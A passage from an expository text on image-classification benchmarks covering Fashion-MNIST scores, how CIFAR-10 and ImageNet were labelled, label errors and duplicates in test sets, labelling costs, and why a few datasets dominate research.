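The best well-documented result on Fashion-MNIST is 96.91% accuracy, or 309 mistakes on the 10,000 test images, from *Fine-Tuning DARTS for Image Classification* (Tanveer, Khan and Kyung, 2020). DARTS searches automatically for a good network design. Tanveer and colleagues added some fixed, hand-designed parts to its search and blanked out random patches of the training images so that the network could not rely on any one detail. Plain DARTS reached 96.57% with the same kind of training. The best hand-designed network they list reached 96.35% and had more than ten times as many weights.

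Some sources also report accuracies above 99%. The top entry in Papers With Code 2's *Image Classification on Fashion-MNIST* is 99.06%, four points ahead of the second. It comes from work on personalised federated learning, in which each of many users gets a model fitted to their own data. A user's data may include only a few kinds of clothing, so the score is probably not comparable with the others. The list omits Tanveer and colleagues, and it ranks two methods last because someone entered their accuracies as 0.904 and 0.902 instead of as percentages.

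*State-of-the-Art Results with the Fashion-MNIST Dataset* (Mukhamediev, 2024) reports 99.65% accuracy from a network with just three convolutional layers. The network's 35 mistakes make this hard to believe. Nine are ankle boots classified as coats, although the two look nothing alike. Ankle boots have the label 9 and coats have the label 4, and handwritten 9s and 4s are among the easiest digits to confuse. Mukhamediev also remarks that some of the misclassified images look like numbers. The line of code printed in the paper loads the clothing images, but the errors suggest that the network was classifying MNIST's digits when it got this score.

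A network that actually recognises clothes should mostly confuse garments of similar shape, such as shirts, T-shirts, pullovers and coats. At 28 by 28 pixels and without colour, a shirt and a thin pullover can have almost the same outline. Coats and shirts were the hardest pair to tell apart in the one-pixel test.

People find these images hard too. In an experiment listed by Zalando Research, people without fashion expertise labelled 1,000 of the test images, with three people labelling each one. The majority answer was right 83.5% of the time. An RBF support vector machine does better, but it was trained on 60,000 examples of how Zalando sorts its products, and nothing in the listing suggests that the people had seen any. Much of what a program learns from this dataset may be how Zalando classifies clothes, such as what it counts as a shirt.

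### Letters, old Japanese script and medical images

EMNIST keeps MNIST's small image size but adds classes by applying MNIST's processing to the letters in NIST's collection. *A Sobel-Gradient MLP Baseline for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2025) reports that a multilayer perceptron using the edges of the strokes as input correctly classifies 98.54% of MNIST's digits and 92.50% of EMNIST's letters, so its error rate on letters is about five times as high. Some of the extra errors are unavoidable because a handwritten lower-case L and a capital I can look the same.

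Kuzushiji-MNIST replaces the digits with ten characters from old Japanese books, written in a cursive style that few people can read today. One character can have several quite different shapes. The files have the same format as MNIST's, so, as with Fashion-MNIST, code written for MNIST can use them once the download address is changed. A committee of three convolutional networks in *Recognition of Handwritten Japanese Characters Using Ensemble of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) was 99.35% accurate on MNIST and 96.37% accurate on Kuzushiji-MNIST.

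MedMNIST replaces MNIST's single dataset of digits with a collection of medical image datasets. It includes chest X-rays, microscope images of tissue and photographs of the retina. The basic version reduces all the images to MNIST's 28 by 28 pixels, and some of the datasets are in colour. The datasets differ in size and type of task, so a method that suits only one sort of image will score unevenly across them.

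### Whether a harder copy solves the problem

A few weeks after releasing Fashion-MNIST, Xiao gave a talk at Amazon in Berlin. Someone in the audience asked whether the dataset would become an excuse for researchers who did not want to work on real problems, since they could now say they had checked their model on two MNISTs. A year later, Xiao answered by pointing to the quality of the 247 papers he had collected that cited or used the dataset. The quality of those papers does not fully answer the objection, which was about what a second MNIST can test.

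Fashion-MNIST has done most to address the first of Zalando's three complaints, that MNIST is too easy. Nine years after its release, the best method still makes about 300 mistakes on its 10,000 test images, and researchers still use it to tell methods apart. *Tensor-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) describes MNIST as a "basic sanity check" and uses Fashion-MNIST to compare ordinary convolutional networks with tensor-augmented ones. Once the networks had 64 or more filters, the ordinary ones could no longer match the tensor-augmented ones.

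The room for improvement is probably smaller than 300 mistakes suggest, however, because some of those images may be too small to show which label is correct, and nobody knows how many. Bigger networks of the same type may already be no more accurate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, cites scores of 92.89% and 92.90% for two well-known designs with 16 and 19 layers, a difference of one test image.

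A subject that seems harder doesn't guarantee a harder benchmark either. *BHDD* (2026), a collection of 87,561 handwritten Burmese digits, has the same kind of task as MNIST in another script. In the paper that introduced it, a small convolutional network misclassified only 47 of the 27,561 test images, an accuracy of 99.83%, so the dataset was about as easy at release as MNIST is now. About half of the mistakes were between 0 and 1, which in Burmese are a closed and an open circle.

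A new dataset can only postpone complaints of overuse. When Fashion-MNIST was released, nobody had used its test images to choose a model. But its creators published the images with their labels, as MNIST's creators had, and thousands of people have since tested models on them.

The third complaint, that MNIST cannot represent modern computer vision, applies to Fashion-MNIST almost unchanged. Each image still shows one centred object on a blank background, in 784 greyscale pixels. Changing this would have broken the programs that Zalando's researchers wanted to keep working, so the format that made the dataset easy to adopt also limits what it can test. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that claims about image classification in general need scores that hold up when the task is set in other relevant ways. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST differ only in what the pictures show, so scores on both provide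 little of that evidence.

Researchers can also keep the digits and change the task, as Wagstaff did by asking for whole ZIP codes. Michael Nielsen, who writes about neural networks, reduced the training set instead. With five training examples of each digit, several classifiers got close to 70% of the held-out digits right, and with ten examples close to 75%. Several of the same methods score above 97% when trained on the full training set.

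## The work of making and labelling images by hand

Researchers without a ready-sorted archive like Zalando's have to find images, label them and check the labels before they can test an idea. Egele, Jacques Junior and colleagues (2024), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, advise teams to look for existing data first, since many public datasets are free to use and reusing one saves considerable money and time. Researchers who collect new images, as laboratories did in the 1950s, also have no published scores to compare with and must run every rival method on those images themselves.

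### CIFAR-10, from search results to dataset

The steps are much the same for any labelled image collection, but those for CIFAR-10 are unusually well documented. In *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, Krizhevsky (2009) describes how he and his colleagues at the University of Toronto chose ten classes and decided what each would include. For example, neither "automobile" nor "truck" includes pickup trucks, which people could reasonably put in either.

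The CIFAR images came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million colour pictures that researchers at MIT and New York University had gathered by entering nouns into search engines. They took the nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, kept roughly the first 3,000 results for each, and shrank every picture to 32 by 32 pixels. Each picture's search term served as a rough label, which Krizhevsky calls "extremely unreliable".

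The search terms were unreliable labels, but they made the work quicker. Each hired student received one class and went through the pictures found under that term, removing the wrong ones rather than choosing among ten names for each picture. Since 3,000 results could not yield 6,000 good images, the students also went through the results for narrower terms, such as cargo ship, ocean liner and frigate for ships.

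The main test on the CIFAR-10 instruction sheet was whether the student would be likely to use the class name if asked for a single basic category for the main object. Students had to reject line drawings and any picture with two equally prominent objects, even two of the right class. They were told to keep pictures with unusual angles, partly hidden objects or cluttered backgrounds. Wrongly keeping a picture counted as a worse mistake than wrongly rejecting one. These rules made the labels clean but left out doubtful pictures, so a CIFAR-10 score applies to photographs that a student found clear.

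The project paid labellers by the hour, so they gained nothing by rushing, and Krizhevsky and his colleagues then checked every label themselves. They removed duplicates by measuring the pixel-by-pixel distance between images, with a threshold loose enough to catch copies re-saved in a compressed format. They then picked 5,000 images of each class at random for the training set and left 1,000 of each for testing.

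The remaining step is to clear the rights. Egele and colleagues give the example of a team that collects data through an online survey but forgets to ask participants for their consent and a transfer of rights, and so cannot use any of it. They recommend first running the whole process quickly on a small scale, to find such gaps while they are easy to fix. CIFAR-10's pictures came from across the web, and the University of Waikato, which redistributes the dataset, lists its licence as "Unclear".

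In 2020 Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu audited Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10's pictures, and found racist and sexist slurs among its categories, with pictures filed under them. According to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane's later account, nobody had audited the collection before. Its creators apologised and withdrew it. In a statement reprinted by The Next Web (2020), they blamed the automatic use of WordNet's nouns and explained that the pictures were too numerous and too small for them to be sure of removing every offensive one by hand. CIFAR-10, which has ten harmless classes and its own labels, remains in use, but researchers can no longer get more pictures of the same kind from the official source.

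### Counting the hours

Suppose a team wants a collection the size of MNIST, 70,000 images, and has three people label each image. At five seconds per label, the 210,000 labels would take about 290 hours. That is more than seven weeks of full-time work for one person, not counting any checking.

Five seconds is realistic for an easy question about a photograph. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), paid online workers took five seconds on average to choose which of two suggested labels fitted an ImageNet picture. Experts who looked up unfamiliar classes took 67 seconds, and at that pace the same 210,000 labels would take one person about 3,900 hours, or roughly two years of work. Digits are much faster, and the person who read NIST's digits at two a second would get through as many in 29 hours.

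The estimate assumes that every candidate image is worth keeping. If a quarter are wrong, the team has to judge about 93,000 to end up with 70,000, which takes about 390 hours instead of 290.

When the first two labels for an image agree, a third cannot change the majority. If each person answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, two people disagree on 9.5% of the images. Asking a third person only about those images gives the same answers as asking three people about every image, and takes about 204 hours. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a more general rule: keep collecting labels for an image until the estimated confidence in the answer passes a threshold. A cap on the number of labels per image stops a few images that may never reach the threshold from using up the budget. If the dataset is small enough to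 label completely, an alternative is to get one label for every image, then collect each further label for whichever image is most uncertain at that point.

The price depends heavily on who does the work. For *Bugs in the Data* (2022), a check of ImageNet's wildlife classes, the researchers paid experts a fixed rate per image, intended to come to about $50 an hour, and the total was nearly $10,000. At that hourly rate, the 290 hours would cost about $14,600.

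### Adding your own digits to MNIST

People who add their own handwriting to MNIST can label it easily, because they know which digits they wrote. Matching the images to MNIST's format takes more work. A phone photograph shows dark ink on greyish, unevenly lit paper, whereas MNIST has bright ink on a background of exactly 0, so the photograph has to be inverted and its background cleared. The digit then has to be scaled and centred as in MNIST, including the half-pixel offset. MNIST's strokes are a few pixels wide, but a thin pen line on a large digit can almost disappear when the image is shrunk.

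The choice of writers also matters, because a new writer may form digits in ways that were rare among the census employees and students who wrote MNIST's. Anyone who collects digits from several people should record who wrote each one, so that no writer appears in both the training set and the test set.

A simple check is to run a network trained on MNIST over the new digits before adding them. A network with a 1% error rate would make about ten mistakes on 1,000 digits, give or take three. Fifty mistakes would be too many to blame on chance, and the first thing to suspect would be how the images were prepared.

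### ImageNet's 49,000 workers

ImageNet was too large for a few students to label. Its makers took their categories from WordNet, collected candidate pictures for each from search engines and the photo-sharing site Flickr, and had them checked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the paper on the ImageNet competition, explains that each worker saw a set of candidate pictures and the definition of one category, with a link to Wikipedia. The worker marked every picture that contained an object in that category, even if the scene was cluttered or the object was partly hidden. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries did this over several years, according to the textbook chapter *Datasets*.

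*Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) repeated ImageNet's labelling procedure and published the terms. Workers in the United States received $1.50 for a task of 480 pictures, shown on ten pages of 48. At five seconds a picture, the task would take 40 minutes, which comes to $2.25 an hour. To earn $15 an hour, a worker would have to judge 80 pictures a minute. Scanning a page for the odd ones out is quicker than labelling pictures one by one, so the real hourly pay was probably between those figures, but paying by the task rewards speed in a way that Krizhevsky's hourly wage did not. The quality check was lenient. On average, 360 of the 480 pictures came from ImageNet, and the researchers rejected a worker's answers if the worker found less than a third of those or chose fewer than 30 pictures overall.

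Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri call this kind of labour "ghost work", because the people who use the finished product rarely know that anyone did it. *Automating Ambiguity* makes a harsher criticism, that labelling through such platforms often contributes to the exploitation of underpaid and undervalued workers. *Bugs in the Data* cites two reasons for recruiting its own annotators, ethical doubts about anonymous crowd work and the need for expertise, since few people can tell one species of beetle from another.

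### Wrong labels in well-known test sets

ImageNet's makers checked a sample of the competition data and found five wrong labels, for an estimated precision of 99.7%. Other researchers later found much higher error rates.

Northcutt and colleagues looked for wrong labels in ten popular test sets, six of images, three of text and one of sound. Checking every item by hand would have been too expensive, so they used a program to choose which items people should check. For each test item, they took the class probabilities estimated by a model that had not trained on that item. From these they estimated how often items of one class carried the label of another, such as tigers labelled "cheetah", and so how many labels were wrong in total. They then flagged that many items, starting with those where the model's probability for another class most exceeded its probability for the given label.

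Five Mechanical Turk workers looked at each flagged item, or at a sample in the two largest datasets. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five thought it fitted. On average the workers rejected about half of the flagged labels, and the ten test sets had at least 3.3% wrong labels. These are the figures for images:

| Test set | Images | Flagged | Workers rejected the label | Share wrong |
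|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| Caltech-256 | 29,780 | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | 50.4 million | 6.8 million | 1,870 of 2,500 checked | 10.12% |

The ImageNet images came from the competition's validation set, which most researchers use because the test set's labels are secret. CIFAR-100 is a companion dataset to CIFAR-10, with 100 classes.

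MNIST has only 15 doubtful labels, but the group of networks with the best published score made nine mistakes, so it must have predicted at least six labels that most of the workers rejected.

These numbers are minimums because people checked only the pictures the program had flagged. When experts reviewed a random sample of unflagged ImageNet pictures, they found problems with the labels of 16%, usually because two labels fitted equally well. Northcutt and colleagues therefore put the true figure for ImageNet closer to 20%. The experts agreed on only 77% of pictures before they discussed the rest.

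In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues in Prague published new annotations for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They found that the original labels of 4,150 images matched none of the objects they had marked, and that another 1,886 images showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes, together 12% of the set. A third of the images showed objects from several classes. For example, a photograph labelled "computer mouse" also contains a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a T-shirt, all of which are ImageNet classes.

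ImageNet's workers judged one proposed category at a time, which probably explains much of the gap between 99.7% precision and 12% wrong labels. A non-expert who sees a sidewinder and reads the definition of a Saharan horned viper has little reason to reject the label, because the two snakes look nearly the same. Volkov and colleagues corrected that label only after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The measured share of pictures with several labels also depends partly on how carefully people look, and earlier relabelling projects put it between 11% and 22%.

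Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 ImageNet models with and without the wrongly labelled pictures and got nearly the same order. But the order largely reversed when they scored the models only on pictures whose wrong label had a clear correction. ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, rose from last place to first, and NASNet, a much larger one, fell from first to 29th. The researchers suggest that large networks learn the labellers' systematic mistakes.

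Some of that reversal comes from how the pictures were chosen. A picture was included only if the 50-layer network ResNet-50 had predicted a class other than the picture's original label and people had agreed with the prediction. This favoured networks that make similar predictions, and ResNet-50 rose from 20th to second. The practical warning still seems sound. On a test set where about 9% of pictures had wrong labels of this kind, against 2.9% in ImageNet, the small ResNet-18 would have beaten ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

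### Test images that are also in the training set

Krizhevsky's pixel comparison missed many duplicates, because a shifted, stretched or recoloured copy can have very different pixel values from the original and still obviously be the same photograph.

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched for copies of CIFAR test images among the training images. They trained a small convolutional network on the training images and used its internal representations to find the most similar training image for each test image. One person inspected the pairs, beginning with the closest, and sorted them into exact duplicates, different versions of the same shot, very similar pictures and different pictures, stopping when 20 pairs in a row were different pictures.

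One group found that 286 CIFAR-10 test images had a duplicate in the training set and 39 had a duplicate elsewhere in the test set, together 3.25% of the test images. In CIFAR-100, 10% of the test images had a duplicate in one of the two sets. The count depends on what a person accepts as a duplicate, and another group put the CIFAR-10 figure at 8%. ResNet-110, a convolutional network, misclassified 5.3% of all CIFAR-10 test images but none of those with a copy in the training set.

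Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new pictures from Tiny Images, which was still available in 2019, and retrained six networks. On average, error rates rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The networks' ranking on CIFAR-100 stayed the same. On CIFAR-10, two networks that had been one test image apart, with error rates of 3.89% and 3.90%, changed places.

Fashion-MNIST also contains duplicate images. In a similar clean-up, *Training on test data* (2019) removed 5.98% of the dataset's test images, and the accuracy of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell from 0.844 to 0.840. Many of the duplicates may exist because shops often sell one design in several colours, which can look identical in small grey pictures.

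### When one careless label is enough

If wrong labels and duplicates shift every model's score by a similar amount, a team that only wants to know which model is better may be spending too much on clean labels. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves a result of this kind for two-class classifiers. With a large, fixed labelling budget, the best way to find the better of two classifiers is to buy one label for each of many images rather than have several people vote on each of fewer images. The team with 210,000 labels to spend would therefore label 210,000 images once each.

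A rough calculation shows why it is better to label more images once than to have three people label each image. Suppose one classifier is more accurate than another by a margin *ε*, and each label is right with probability *q*, independently of the classifiers' mistakes. Each test image scores +1 if only the better classifier agrees with the label, −1 if only the worse one does, and 0 otherwise, so the average score is (2*q* − 1)*ε*. If labels are right 90% of the time, the measured margin is therefore 80% of the true one. A majority of three such labels is right 97.2% of the time, which raises the measured margin to 94% of the true one, an increase by a factor of 1.18. Spending the same money on three times as many images instead reduces the chance variation in the average by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. In general, voting by three people multiplies the measured margin by 1 + 2*q*(1 −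 *q*), which is never more than 1.5 and so always less than √3.

Dorner and Hardt's full proof covers large budgets and many cases in which labels and classifiers tend to err on the same images. For small budgets they checked nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer and found no exception. The rule fails if extra images are expensive, or if the label mistakes systematically favour the worse classifier. Large networks that copy labellers' mistakes could cause such a bias, though they do not seem to at ImageNet's level of error, since the ranking barely changed when Northcutt and colleagues removed the bad labels.

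The result applies only to ranking classifiers. If 90% of the labels are right, a perfect classifier scores 90%, so anyone who needs to know how often a system will fail in use still has to pay for accurate labels.

### Ways round labelling by hand

The easiest way to get more labelled images is to alter ones that already have labels, which is called data augmentation. On LeCun's 1999 leaderboard, which *Datasets* reproduces, adding distorted copies of the training digits cut the error rate of a multilayer perceptron with 300 hidden units from 4.7% to 3.6%. Straightening slanted digits reduced the same network's error rate more, to 1.6%.

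In 2003 Patrice Simard and colleagues at Microsoft introduced elastic distortions, which imitate the wobble of a writer's hand. A program gives every pixel a small random shift, smooths the shifts so that neighbouring pixels move together, and redraws the digit as an extra training image. According to LeCun and Cortes's MNIST page, a perceptron with 800 hidden units had an error rate of 1.6% without extra images, 1.1% with simple slants, shifts and stretches, and 0.7% with elastic distortions. A convolutional network trained with elastic distortions had an error rate of 0.4%.

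Augmentation requires someone to know which changes keep the label correct. A mirrored shoe is still a shoe, but a mirrored 2 is not a 2, and a 6 turned upside down is a 9. Augmentation also cannot add kinds of variation that the collection lacks. For example, distorting a plain 7 will not add the bar that many of NIST's students drew through theirs.

Some datasets use labels that already exist, as with NIST's forms and Zalando's products. The quality of these labels depends on why people made them. QuickDraw has the most wrong labels of the image sets that Northcutt and colleagues examined. Its sketches come from an online game that told players what to draw, and many do not look like the object named. Volkov and colleagues recommend sources that specialists maintain, such as iNaturalist, where naturalists verify each other's identifications of wildlife photographs.

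The text around pictures on the web is a much larger source of labels than hand labelling. Hardt's group used it to build ImageNot, which has the same size and number of classes as ImageNet but no human labelling. A program chose the pictures only by how closely their captions matched the class. In *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the group reports that well-known network designs ranked in exactly the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Hand labelling at ImageNet's scale therefore seems to have been unnecessary, at least for comparing designs.

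Models can also learn well from captions. In Volkov and colleagues' 2026 tests, SigLIP2-g, the best model trained on web pictures and their text, classified 89.0% of ImageNet's validation pictures correctly under the new labels. EVA-02, the best model trained on ImageNet's own labels, reached 91.4%. Correcting the labels had raised SigLIP2-g's score by 2.25 points and EVA-02's by only 0.05, which fits the idea that models trained on ImageNet pick up its labelling habits.

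General-purpose chat models are weaker labellers. GPT-5.4 agreed with the new labels on 77.6% of the pictures, so it would get more than a fifth of the labels wrong if it labelled ImageNet unaided. People and models do better together. In an earlier trial by the same group, on difficult pictures where GPT-4o and trained annotators disagreed, the annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own about half the time, and otherwise judged that they had been right.

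Volkov and colleagues had seven trained annotators relabel the pictures with help from models. One model drew boxes around likely objects and another gave its 20 best guesses for the picture, and the annotators could accept, change or ignore these suggestions. The instructions had to change repeatedly during the work, as people asked whether a toy gun counts as a gun or whether a reflection in a mirror counts as an object. The annotators are now going through the pictures again with the final rules and suggestions from stronger models. As with NIST's checkers, a suggestion makes a doubtful label easier to accept. If the suggestions come from models like those being tested, the score may partly measure how much the models resemble each other.

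Meta automated more of the work with Segment Anything, a 2023 model that draws outlines around objects. Annotators corrected outlines proposed by an early version, and as Meta retrained the model on their corrections, the average time per outline fell from 34 to 14 seconds. In the final stage the model drew outlines without annotators, and these make up nearly all of the 1.1 billion in the published collection. The outlines have no class names, so nobody had to decide which class each object belonged to, as ImageNet's annotators did.

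An image generator can produce pictures that are already labelled, because the class requested serves as the label. Shekoofeh Azizi and colleagues at Google tried this in 2023 with a generator fine-tuned on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained only on generated pictures classified about 69% of real test photographs correctly, compared with about 76% for one trained on the real training set. Adding the generated pictures to the real ones raised this to about 78%. However, the generator had itself learned the classes from ImageNet's labelled photographs.

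## Why a few datasets are used again and again

Researchers have published thousands of labelled datasets, but many papers use the same few. Papers With Code 2's *Datasets* page lists 19,997 datasets with the number of papers linked to each. CIFAR-10 has the most, with 16,145, followed by ImageNet with 15,430. MNIST has 7,651 and Fashion-MNIST has 3,202. People reuse existing data because collecting and labelling images takes work, but that doesn't explain why so many of them choose the same datasets.

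### How a dataset becomes the standard

Orr and Kang, drawing on a study of ImageNet's history, describe how a dataset can become a standard through an informal process. A team tests a new model on a dataset, perhaps chosen only because it was easy to get. If the paper becomes well known, other teams with similar models need scores on the same data to show that theirs are better. Each new paper adds a score to compare with, and people come to treat the dataset's popularity as evidence of its quality. Anyone who builds a better dataset usually still has to compare it with the old one.

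In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues cite the complaint that researchers need record scores on well-established benchmarks to get published, and that this holds back new ideas. They add that a good score on a famous dataset earns a researcher credibility even when a more specialised dataset would suit the problem better.

Many scores on MNIST and CIFAR-10 have already been published, so researchers can compare a new image classifier with existing ones without retraining them. Software libraries also make popular datasets easy to obtain. TensorFlow supplies CIFAR-10 as a ready-made 162 MiB download, and about a dozen libraries and platforms include Fashion-MNIST. The Ultralytics vision library downloads MNIST automatically the first time a user names it, and it also offers a 160-image subset, with eight training and eight test images of each digit, for checking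 that a program runs.

Small datasets also take less storage, time and electricity to experiment with. A small network trains on MNIST in minutes on a laptop. The ImageNet competition data take up 130 GB, more than 700 times as much as the CIFAR-10 download. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (Wilson, Millard and colleagues, 2026) reports that training ResNet-50 on ImageNet with one graphics processor used 0.394 kWh per pass through the training images, including the host machine's electricity. A typical run of 300 passes would therefore use about 118 kWh, and trying fifty settings would take about 5,900 kWh.

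ImageNet is nearly as popular as CIFAR-10 even though training on it takes much more computing, so low computing needs can't be the main reason a dataset is reused. Wilson and colleagues estimate that researchers trained models on ImageNet from scratch about 46,000 times between 2017 and 2025. The figure is rough, because they took the share of ImageNet papers at one conference that reported such training and applied it to all publications that mention ImageNet. Still, many researchers have been willing to do the extra computing to get results that others will recognise.

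### Measuring concentration

Koch and colleagues measured how unevenly researchers spread their work over datasets. They used Papers with Code, a website where volunteers and software linked machine-learning papers to their code, datasets and scores. They counted each paper's use of a dataset as one usage, so a paper that tested a model on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 counted as two usages. For each of 133 tasks, such as face recognition, they calculated how concentrated usages were among datasets in each year from 2015 to 2020.

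Koch and colleagues measured the concentration of dataset use with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. Suppose the papers on some task use four datasets 60, 25, 10 and 5 times. The four datasets form six pairs, whose uses differ by 35, 50, 55, 15, 20 and 5, or 30 on average. Each dataset is used 25 times on average. With the correction they apply for small samples, the Gini coefficient is the average difference divided by twice the average number of uses, which gives 30/50, or 0.60.

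By 2020, the median task had a Gini coefficient of 0.60. For comparison, Koch and colleagues cite World Bank income figures ranging from about 0.25 in Slovenia to 0.63 in South Africa. After allowing for each task's size and age, they estimate that concentration rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. Computer vision followed the general trend. The rise was smaller in language processing, though its size depended on the statistical model.

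The coefficient can rise without researchers crowding onto the leading datasets. If four more datasets with one usage each join the example above, the coefficient rises from 0.60 to 0.77, although the top dataset's share of usages falls slightly, from 60% to 58%. Some of the increase may come from new datasets that few researchers use. Of the 4,384 datasets that Koch and colleagues found on the site, 3,760 had fewer than five papers by a strict count. Only eight had more than 500 usages, including MNIST and ImageNet.

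Research outside computer vision shows a similar pattern. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) covers 517 papers on systems that suggest films or products to users. The papers used 270 datasets in total, but much of the testing used only a few of them.

### Datasets borrowed from other tasks

Koch and colleagues also calculated, for each task, the share of dataset use that went to datasets created for a different task. The median share was 57.8% across all tasks, 71.9% in computer vision and 27.4% in language processing.

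The 71.9% figure for vision is a median, so half of the vision communities borrowed less than that. "Another task" can also mean a closely related one. Researchers created ImageNet for recognising and locating objects, for example, and others now use it to test programs that generate images. Orr and Kang therefore overstate the figure when they cite it as showing that over 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent vision papers came from other domains. The medians also depend on which communities are counted. When Koch and colleagues included smaller tasks, the overall figure rose from about 58% to about 70%.

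Image generation is an extreme case of borrowing datasets from other tasks. Only 7.49% of papers on it used datasets developed for generating images, and only one of the most popular datasets was developed for that purpose. A shortage of purpose-built datasets doesn't seem to explain the borrowing in general. In the median vision community, 53.3% of the different datasets in use came from work on the community's own task, but researchers used them less often than the borrowed ones.

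Borrowing a dataset is not always a problem. Some researchers add new labels to old images to suit the new task, while others use the dataset unchanged. The Papers with Code data did not separate the two practices. Using a dataset unchanged is riskier, because a score on it may be a poor measure of performance on the new task.

### Twelve institutions

Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 dataset usages in 26,535 papers, with each dataset credited to the institution of the last author of the paper that introduced it. In a looser count of 78,289 usages, nine institutions accounted for more than half, including Princeton, Stanford, Microsoft, Google and AT&T. AT&T is presumably there because of MNIST, so the list partly reflects a few very successful datasets rather than steady production by the same laboratories.

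Koch and colleagues suspect that reliance on a few datasets lets a small number of wealthy institutions steer the field's research, but they say they cannot test this with their data. They also offer an innocent explanation for the reliance, that large datasets are expensive to build and some need material that few organisations have, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars.

For a long time, researchers also had little to gain from making a dataset. Vanschoren explains in *Benchmarking (in) AI research* that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021 because only four of 1,903 papers it had accepted introduced new datasets. The new track accepted 174 of almost 500 submissions. Koch and colleagues doubt that rewarding such work will be enough to diversify the datasets in use, because a few well-resourced institutions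 are responsible for most current benchmarks. They also want substantial funding for people at poorer institutions to create datasets.

### Benchmarks that few people use, and benchmarks that fill up

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language, using data from the same website. Only 51% of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. The most popular 5% of vision datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 95% combined. In language processing, the top 10% appeared in as many papers as the rest.

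Ott and colleagues tracked the best score on each benchmark over time to see how quickly benchmarks stop being useful. They kept the series with at least five entries spread over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, and used a program to sort the curves by shape. In 460 of them, the best score rose steadily. In 378, about a third, it came close to its final level very early and then barely moved. In the other 241, it stayed almost flat until a sudden jump.

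An early plateau can mean that scores have reached the highest level the data allow, that methods have stalled, or that people have lost interest. The curves alone don't show which. Ott and colleagues give CIFAR-10 as an example of scores reaching their limit, and note that CIFAR-100 still had room for improvement. Even so, researchers were setting new records on both old and new image-classification benchmarks in 2021.

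One study compared 20 heavily used datasets with 20 little-used ones, all with first results in 2018. Seven of the popular datasets had a dedicated leaderboard, and none of the unpopular ones did. Ten of the popular datasets had a first or last author at a leading company or university, compared with four of the unpopular ones. Launching a dataset as part of a competition made no clear difference. With only 40 datasets, the comparison can't show whether a leaderboard attracts users or whether people who make good datasets also tend to set one up.

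### The end of Papers with Code

These studies are hard to extend to the present because Papers with Code, the website they relied on, has closed. The site began in 2018, and Facebook bought it in December 2019. Coursera reports that it shut down in July 2025 and that its data remain public. The *paperswithcode Archive* from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, includes the old score tables and about 300,000 links between papers and code. Papers With Code 2 is a community site built from that archive.

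Some material was harder to find. Arnaud asked on Hugging Face's forum what had happened to data hosted on the old site, and found no one there who knew (*Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration*). In May 2026, Niels Rogge announced a revival under the old name in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*. The new site had about 3,000 results at that point, and its leaderboards can show several scores for one benchmark, such as a model's speed and accuracy.

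The old site was never complete. Koch and colleagues found 58.9% of the papers from ten leading conferences on it, though those papers had received 89.3% of the citations. Ott and colleagues estimated that it held about a third of all record scores, but this is uncertain because only 14 of the 365 papers they sampled reported a record.

The paper counts on Papers With Code 2 therefore largely stop in mid-2025. They are cumulative, and Koch and colleagues warn that the old site's software could link a paper to a dataset just because the dataset's name appeared several times. Surveys of single topics avoid that problem. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) reviews research on model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model by sending it many inputs and recording its answers. The datasets that appeared in the most papers it covers were CIFAR-10 (38 papers), MNIST (21) and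 Fashion-MNIST (18).

Downloads are a more current measure, but a noisy one, because they include students' exercises and automatic software tests. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MNIST* showed 97,708 downloads in a month in late July 2026. A paper-tracking site's page *MNIST* gave 149,320 in June, and its page *FashionMNIST* gave 28,480 for Fashion-MNIST. These numbers cover only the copies on Hugging Face. ImageNet's counts are larger. Wilson and colleagues found 876 copies and variants of it on Hugging Face on 1 December 2025. The 214 with the competition subset's name in their titles had more than 2.5 million downloads in total, about 55 for each training run in the published research.

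### What shared tests are worth

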